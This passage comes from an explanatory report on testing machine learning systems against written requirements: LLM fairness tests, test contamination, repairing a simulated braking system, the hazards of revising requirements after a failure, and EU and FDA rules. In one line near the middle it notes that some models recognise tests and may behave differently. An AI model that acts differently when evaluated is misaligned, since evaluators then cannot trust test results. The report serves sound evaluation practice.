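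The study used one prompt and one-word answers, with reasoning switched off for the GPT-5 models. An employer that uses a longer prompt or asks for something other than a yes or no could get different results. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries from matched résumés. GPT-4o-mini's estimates averaged $899 more for the male versions, but Gao and colleagues found that the same model offered women more interviews. A fairness result for one output is therefore weak evidence about another.

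Part of the salary gap that Keita and colleagues found came from wording, because the male versions of their résumés also used words like "decisive" and the female versions used words like "empathetic". When they varied names and wording separately on 300 résumés, the male-coded words raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Testers who want to measure the effect of a name should change only the name.

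In the request notes, the hospital group swaps names associated with different ethnic groups but keeps the patient's sex the same, because sex can be relevant to the diagnosis. The share of notes marked urgent may differ by at most 1 percentage point between the two versions. If 7.4% of pairs get different replies, as with GPT-5.4-mini, the test needs about 6,300 pairs for 80% power. Creating these pairs is far easier than finding more patients with collapsed lungs, because each pair needs only one real note.

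### Changing the fact that decides the answer

A tool that marked every note urgent would pass all the invariance tests, so the group also changes the decisive fact and checks that the reply changes.

Some models fail this kind of test badly. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) inserted contradictions into competition maths problems to make them unsolvable, and people checked all 164 rewrites. The Skywork model never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. A tool that behaved like this might keep marking a note urgent after the symptoms had been replaced. The hospital group has radiologists edit urgent notes until they agree that each has become routine, and requires the tool's reply to change in at least 95% of cases. The radiologists also edit routine notes to make them urgent.

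Deciding which facts are irrelevant also takes judgement. Basu and Chakraborty changed the prestige of a source, for example from a leading bank's analyst to an amateur investor's blog, while keeping the company's financial figures the same. Across the 11 models, this changed 22.6% of investment decisions. They count every change as a fault, but an investor might reasonably trust one source more than the other. Their test of wording is easier to defend, because "95% of patients survived" and "5% of patients died" state the same fact. Once the radiologists agree that a doctor's seniority should not affect urgency, the group changes the seniority of the doctor who wrote the request note.

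### What can distort the results

**Answers that vary between runs.** A language model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the tool marks a borderline note urgent with probability $p = 0.9$. Two runs on the identical note then disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p) = 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

A tester who changes the patient's name between runs might wrongly attribute a difference in output to the name. The group therefore also runs unchanged notes twice and compares how often the outputs differ with and without the name change.

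Basu and Chakraborty estimated the noise in model decisions by changing only punctuation or a single synonym, which altered about 5% of decisions. On average, changing names altered 2.2% of decisions, changing wording altered 5.0% and changing prestige altered 5.8%. Most of these effects are hard to distinguish from noise, although the effect on investment decisions is clearly larger. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 1.3% of its decisions overall, so the noise must differ between models, and each model needs its own baseline.

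Testers can check a tool's one-word reply automatically, but if the tool also had to explain its decision, they would probably use another language model to grade the explanations. If that grader wrongly rejected 3% of good explanations, a perfect tool would fail a requirement that allows at most 2% errors.

Testers can check a grader much as they check the tool. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) proposes measuring whether a grader's verdict stays the same when only the presentation changes and changes when a success becomes a failure. When Fu and colleagues used a model to compare pairs of answers, they showed it each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if it was the same both times. The hospital group would also have radiologists grade a sample of explanations without seeing the model's verdicts.

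**Test items seen in training.** A model may have seen a published test and its answers during training. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* reports that Qwen detected fewer contradictions in problems that were more familiar to it, though the link was weaker and uncertain among problems of similar length. Sun and colleagues deleted the final question from school maths problems, and models still gave the expected answer 20% to 40% of the time. The models may have memorised the problems, but they could also have guessed the missing question. For example, one problem describes somebody buying and repairing a house that then rises in value, and a reader could easily guess that it asks for the profit. The hospital group bases its test notes on recent unpublished notes, removes anything that identifies a patient, and has the supplier agree not to train on the test notes.

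Some models show signs of recognising a test and may behave differently as a result, so test notes should look as much like real ones as possible.

### Keeping the requirements as a test suite

Software teams often run automatic tests whenever they change a program. Alenezi describes the same practice for language models, where the tests serve as the written requirement. The team keeps every version of the test suite and records which version each release passed.

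According to Alenezi, a system's behaviour depends on its code, data, model, prompt and computing environment, so the hospital group reruns the suite after a change to any of these, even one sentence added to the prompt. It asks the supplier for a fixed version of the model where possible. It also runs the suite every week when it has made no changes itself, in case the supplier has changed something.

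There is good reason to expect that testing each change will help. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, while the later GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap, so replacing a model can alter a fairness result. The redesign that helped Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently harmed GPT-5.2, so teams should also test redesigns before accepting them. But neither study measured whether teams with test suites release fewer faulty systems. Alenezi's literature review concludes that the direction of the benefit is well established but its size is "insufficiently quantified".

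A test suite can also make a trivial change look like progress. Basu and Chakraborty found five changed decisions in 300 cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5, then revised the prompt and found four. They count this as a further reduction in bias, but a difference of one case could easily be due to chance.

Testing on the same notes after every change creates the reuse problem that the group had with its X-rays. The group therefore uses one set of notes during development and adds to it any real note that a doctor reports as wrongly marked. It keeps a separate set for release decisions and replaces those notes after each use.

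## Failed tests, the release decision and what regulators ask to see

The X-ray model passed R1 and R3 but failed R2, so the hospital group's own rules forbid a release until it has reviewed the cause. The review could lead to any of five decisions:

- change the model, its training data or the system around it, and test the new version
- narrow the operating domain, so that nobody uses the model where it failed
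- revise the requirement, if the failure shows that the requirement was wrong
- gather more evidence, if the test was too small to settle the matter
- do not release the model

The right choice depends on why the model failed. If it had failed R1, the group would have narrowed the operating domain by keeping the model off portable scanners. Narrowing does not help with R2, because using the model only on men would deny women the faster reading. More evidence helps only when a result is inconclusive, as the R2 result is. If the whole confidence interval for the gap had been above 5 points, a larger sample would almost certainly have confirmed the failure.

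### Repairing a braking system layer by layer

Bennaceur and colleagues used their simulated car, which failed to brake for some children, to demonstrate REAL, a procedure for tracing failures to their causes and repairing them. In the car's braking system, a model called YOLOv5 detects pedestrians in camera images and gives each detection a confidence score, and a controller with fixed rules applies the brakes.

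REAL starts by searching for failures. Engineers write a grammar, a set of rules for combining pedestrians, surroundings and behaviour into a scene. A program generates scenes from the grammar, runs them in a driving simulator, and then builds new scenes from the ones that led to a collision, late braking or needless braking.

The engineers next discard failures outside the operating domain. Let $\theta$ describe a scene and $D(\theta)$ the facts that hold in it. With specification $S$ and requirement $R$, a failure counts only if

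$$D(\theta), S \not\models R \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi_{\text{valid}}(D(\theta)) = \text{true}$$

where $\Phi_{\text{valid}}$ checks that the scene is physically plausible and within the stated limits. The engineers group the remaining failures into obstacles, meaning conditions that prevent the system from meeting its requirement. They then repair one of four layers (the data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirement) and search again, since a repair can cause new failures.

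In 25 baseline runs, the detector was unreliable for both adults and children. The researchers then varied one factor at a time. The car consistently missed children, and it sometimes braked late for adults who were close to it or wore bright clothing. In 50% fog, which the researchers counted as inside the operating domain, it again missed the children. They identified three obstacles: small pedestrians, poor contrast with the background, and fog. These are the repairs they tried:

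| Layer | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A larger version of the detector | Standard accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked late at short distances |
| Data | Training on 1,000 more examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenes fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Data | Training on 50 examples of failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures remained |
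| System | Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| Requirement | Stated limits on visibility, confidence and speed of detection | Not measured separately |

The researchers attribute the larger detector's late braking to its slower processing, which took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. That seems doubtful, because a car at 50 km/h travels about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. The delay would matter only if it made the system skip images.

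The successful repairs were tested in only a few runs. Two collisions in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 23%. The original fog test had five runs for each type of pedestrian, and if the repeat was the same size, five successes show only that the car brakes at least 55% of the time. Braking gently at low confidence probably also makes the car brake needlessly more often. An earlier change to the detector and its thresholds had that effect, but the evaluation does not report how often either version braked needlessly.

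Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that no outside stakeholders took part and that they did not compare REAL with another process. A team that noticed the missed children without using REAL might have added the same training examples. The experiment is better evidence for trying repairs at several layers than for REAL itself, because the more accurate detector did not solve the problem, but better-chosen data and a more cautious controller both helped.

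### Revising a requirement without moving the target

REAL's last repair changed the requirement instead of the car, by adding a limit on visibility. This is a reasonable response to fog that nobody had considered, but it is also an easy way to cheat, because failures in thick fog stop counting once thick fog is outside the operating domain. The new limit protects pedestrians only if the car detects thick fog and refuses to drive itself; otherwise it improves the test result without making the car safer.

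A team that wants to revise a requirement after a model fails it can ask whether it would have made the same revision if the model had passed. New information about the harm or the intended use justifies a revision, but the failure alone does not. The people who set the original requirement should approve the change, and the revised version should still address the original harm. The team should keep the old result on record and test the revised requirement on new data. Otherwise the team could fit the requirement to the test images, just as engineers can fit a model to them.

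Undocumented revisions cause trouble even when nobody intends to cheat. Saeeda and Abraham use the term requirements debt for the gaps that build up when people change a system without updating and rechecking its requirements. Their interviewees from the car industry described software updates that arrive faster than testers can verify them. They also described risk analyses that produce different scores when the method changes, so a car could appear safer without having changed. Another interviewee said that safety tests once shared across Europe now differ between countries, so teams have to maintain several versions of a requirement.

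### What the group does about R2

At the review meeting, an engineer suggests raising the limit in R2 from 5 points to 6. The model would then pass, because the confidence limit for the gap was 5.5 points. The group refuses because nobody has learned anything new about the harm of a missed flag.

A clinician suggests changing R2 to limit the gap in both directions. This is an honest revision because the group had recognised the weakness before the test and the change makes R2 stricter. The model would still fail the revised requirement.

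Radiologists then sort the test cases by the size of the collapse:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Large collapses flagged | 338 of 356 (95%) | 362 of 381 (95%) |
| Small collapses flagged | 54 of 90 (60%) | 39 of 65 (60%) |
| All collapses flagged | 392 of 446 (87.9%) | 401 of 446 (89.9%) |

The model is equally sensitive for women and men with collapses of the same size, but more of the women's collapses were small. R2 should still count collapses of every size, because it exists to prevent longer waits, and a woman whose small collapse goes unflagged waits longer whatever the reason. Someone proposes comparing only collapses of similar size, which is more tempting than a 6-point limit because the group makes the same comparison when it checks for reliance on chest drains. If the radiologists had agreed before the test that small collapses need no flag, the group could have left them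 out, but doing so now would change the requirement after seeing the result.

The group keeps the 5-point limit and uses the table to choose a repair. Small collapses are hard for the model to detect, as small pedestrians were for the braking system, so the engineers add more examples of them to the training data. If this raised sensitivity for small collapses from 60% to 75% and changed nothing else, the gap would shrink from 2 points to about 1.1, and both sexes would benefit.

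The repair would also mean the next test needs fewer cases. For an 80% chance of passing if the true gap is 2 points, the current model needs about 1,340 cases of each sex, and the repaired model would need about 640. The group chooses to allow a 2.5% risk of a wrong pass this time instead of 5%, which raises the 640 to about 810 but keeps the risk over both attempts to about 7%. The repaired model also has to pass R1 and R3 on new images.

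Delaying the release also means that patients the current model would have helped will wait as long as before. In every 1,000 X-rays, it would flag about 44 of the 50 collapsed lungs. The group accepts this because radiologists still read every image. Meanwhile, it runs the current model without showing anyone the flags, to find problems with the scanners and software while leaving patient care unaffected.

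### When the number improves and the quality does not

A team that repairs a model to pass a particular test may improve only the test result. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) defines specification overfitting as focusing a system so heavily on a specified measure that the underlying quality or the main task suffers. Raising the alert threshold for men to pass R2 would be an example.

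The review examined 74 papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured qualities such as robustness and fairness. Of these, 62 also tried to improve the scores. Sixteen of the 62 neither reported a second measure of this kind nor examined the effect on the main task in detail, so they could easily have missed damage elsewhere. Only two of the 74 papers did both. The review selected the most cited papers in each field and year, so less prominent work may differ. Its counts show how often researchers failed to look for specification overfitting, not how often it happened.

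The braking experiment is a later example. The larger detector's accuracy score rose by 17%, but the car still braked too late at short distances.

Fairness measures are especially vulnerable to manipulation because each reduces a broad idea to one formula. Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* that such measures are easy to manipulate when there is strong pressure to optimise them. They propose paying more attention to which examples go into the test and giving stakeholders a larger role.

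The simplest protection is to keep some measures that the engineers did not try to improve. A model trained on more examples of small collapses might start to flag them in healthy lungs, so the hospital group checks false flags as well as R2. Even a broad set of tests has limits. HateCheck, described by Roth and colleagues, tests 29 aspects of hate speech detection, but its creators warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks the particular weaknesses tested.

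### When requirements conflict

Adding a constraint doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate, because a pipeline can usually produce many models with the same held-out score, and some of them may already satisfy the constraint. For example, the rules imposed on the prostate and bladder cancer models did not lower either model's AUC.

A constraint lowers a model's score on held-out data when it removes a shortcut that also works on that data. The model for choosing between search algorithms scored lower when it could use only stable features, so the restricted version was the better choice only for someone who expected the scale of the problems to change.

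Sometimes an apparent loss of accuracy comes from a faulty label. In the earlier example of an algorithm that used medical costs as a stand-in for illness, group B had 200 seriously ill patients, of whom 120 had high costs. A better model might flag 180 of the 200. If the test used high cost as the correct label, at least 60 of those flags would count as errors, even though all 180 patients were seriously ill. Before accepting a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, a team should check what its accuracy figure measures.

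Other conflicts are real. Lowering the X-ray model's alert threshold would catch more small collapses but produce more false flags. The group can first try to improve both results by retraining or adding data. If that fails, someone has to decide which requirement to relax, preferably before seeing which choice would let the current model pass.

Research offers little help with that decision. Roth and colleagues found that 59 of the 74 papers gave no advice on how to use their measures during development, and only one gave a concrete recommendation. That paper, on predictive models in healthcare, recommended choosing models by their calibration within each group of patients and then setting decision thresholds for each group. It also advised involving stakeholders and considering the effects of the resulting decisions.

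### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, these include software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or acts as a safety component in robot-assisted surgery.

Article 10 requires providers to document where their data came from, how people prepared and labelled them, and what the provider assumed they represent. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose and place of use. Providers must also look for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The answers to the hospital group's five questions about its archive would supply much of this record.

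Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and providers must state the accuracy level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test the system against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit its purpose. Neither article sets a minimum figure, so providers must choose their own thresholds and justify them. Roth and colleagues note that policymakers have not agreed on how to define or measure robustness, or on how much is enough.

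These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so the later date would probably apply to the X-ray model. A type of system already on the market by the relevant date can stay there without meeting these duties until its design changes significantly, so a team that retrains every year should find out early whether a new version counts as a significant change.

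The duties in Articles 9 to 15 could still change for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law protects people equally well, and it may limit the duties in those cases.

The same regulation lets providers of high-risk systems use specially protected personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must delete the protected data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A team that plans to test each year's model for ethnic differences may therefore have to collect the data again.

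Providers will normally show compliance by following harmonised standards, which EU standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that meets such a standard is presumed to meet the parts of the Act that the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one harmonised standard had appeared by that update, and the rest were still in development.

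That standard is EN 18286, the first in a planned series (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17. The standard covers quality management, meaning how an organisation runs and checks its work, so the hospital group cannot use it to determine whether a 5-point gap is acceptable.

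Much depends on who writes the remaining standards, since they could turn a word like "appropriate" into a particular test. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, called for more openness in that work in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. Roth and colleagues argue that the Act assumes both that every requirement has a measure that captures it and that changing a system to satisfy the measure will not harm the system in other ways. Specification overfitting occurs when those assumptions fail.

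### What the US regulator asks for

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices recommends that companies set their own performance goals in advance. It sets no general minimum for accuracy, robustness or fairness. It also recommends that companies describe how they collected and labelled their data, explain how the test data represent the intended patients, and report results for relevant subgroups, such as patients of different ages or sexes and images from different equipment.

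R1 and R2 fit this approach well, but the FDA could still disagree with the hospital group's figures. For X-ray software of this kind, the FDA may, as it did with VUNO's product, give more weight to an earlier product's results than to a threshold the group derived itself.

The FDA also has a procedure for planned updates, set out in final guidance in December 2024. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, provided they pass the tests in the plan.

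Such a plan could cover yearly retraining on new X-rays. The group would have to write down in advance what R1, R2 and R3 require of each new version, which makes it harder to change the requirements later. Extending the model to children would change its intended use, so the extension would probably need a new application.

### Building a safety case

A regulator, hospital or insurer may also ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of that argument that covers a machine learning model.

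AMLAS has six stages. The team defines the model's role in the larger system, derives safety requirements for the model, justifies its data, documents the training, verifies the finished model and checks it within that system. At each stage, the team records its evidence and explains how that evidence supports a claim. The people who verify the model use data that its developers have not seen.

AMLAS provides no thresholds either. The team has to derive them from the hazards of the whole system, as Pai did for the model that looks for No Entry signs. For R1, the hospital group's argument would run roughly as follows:

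| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A sensitivity of 0.85 is safe enough | The harm analysis, which assumes that radiologists read every image | Radiologists start to skip unflagged images |
| The test X-rays represent actual use | Records of how staff collected them, including on night shifts | A manufacturer updates its scanner software |
| The model meets the threshold | 256 of 283 cases flagged, with a lower confidence limit of 87.2% | The engineers retrain the model |
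| Staff use the model as intended | Checks on which images it receives | A hospital starts using it on children |

AMLAS requires the model's safety requirements to cover performance and robustness, so R1 fits easily. R3 could count as a robustness requirement. R2 belongs in a safety case only if the team treats unequal waiting times as a hazard, so a fairness requirement may need a separate argument.

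People who write a safety case can also convince themselves too easily. After a British Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise, partly because those involved assumed that the aircraft was already safe. Including the evidence against release helps guard against this. The hospital group's file therefore contains the failed R2 test, the proposal to raise the limit to 6 points and the reason for rejecting it, so an outside reader can see that any later pass came on the second attempt.
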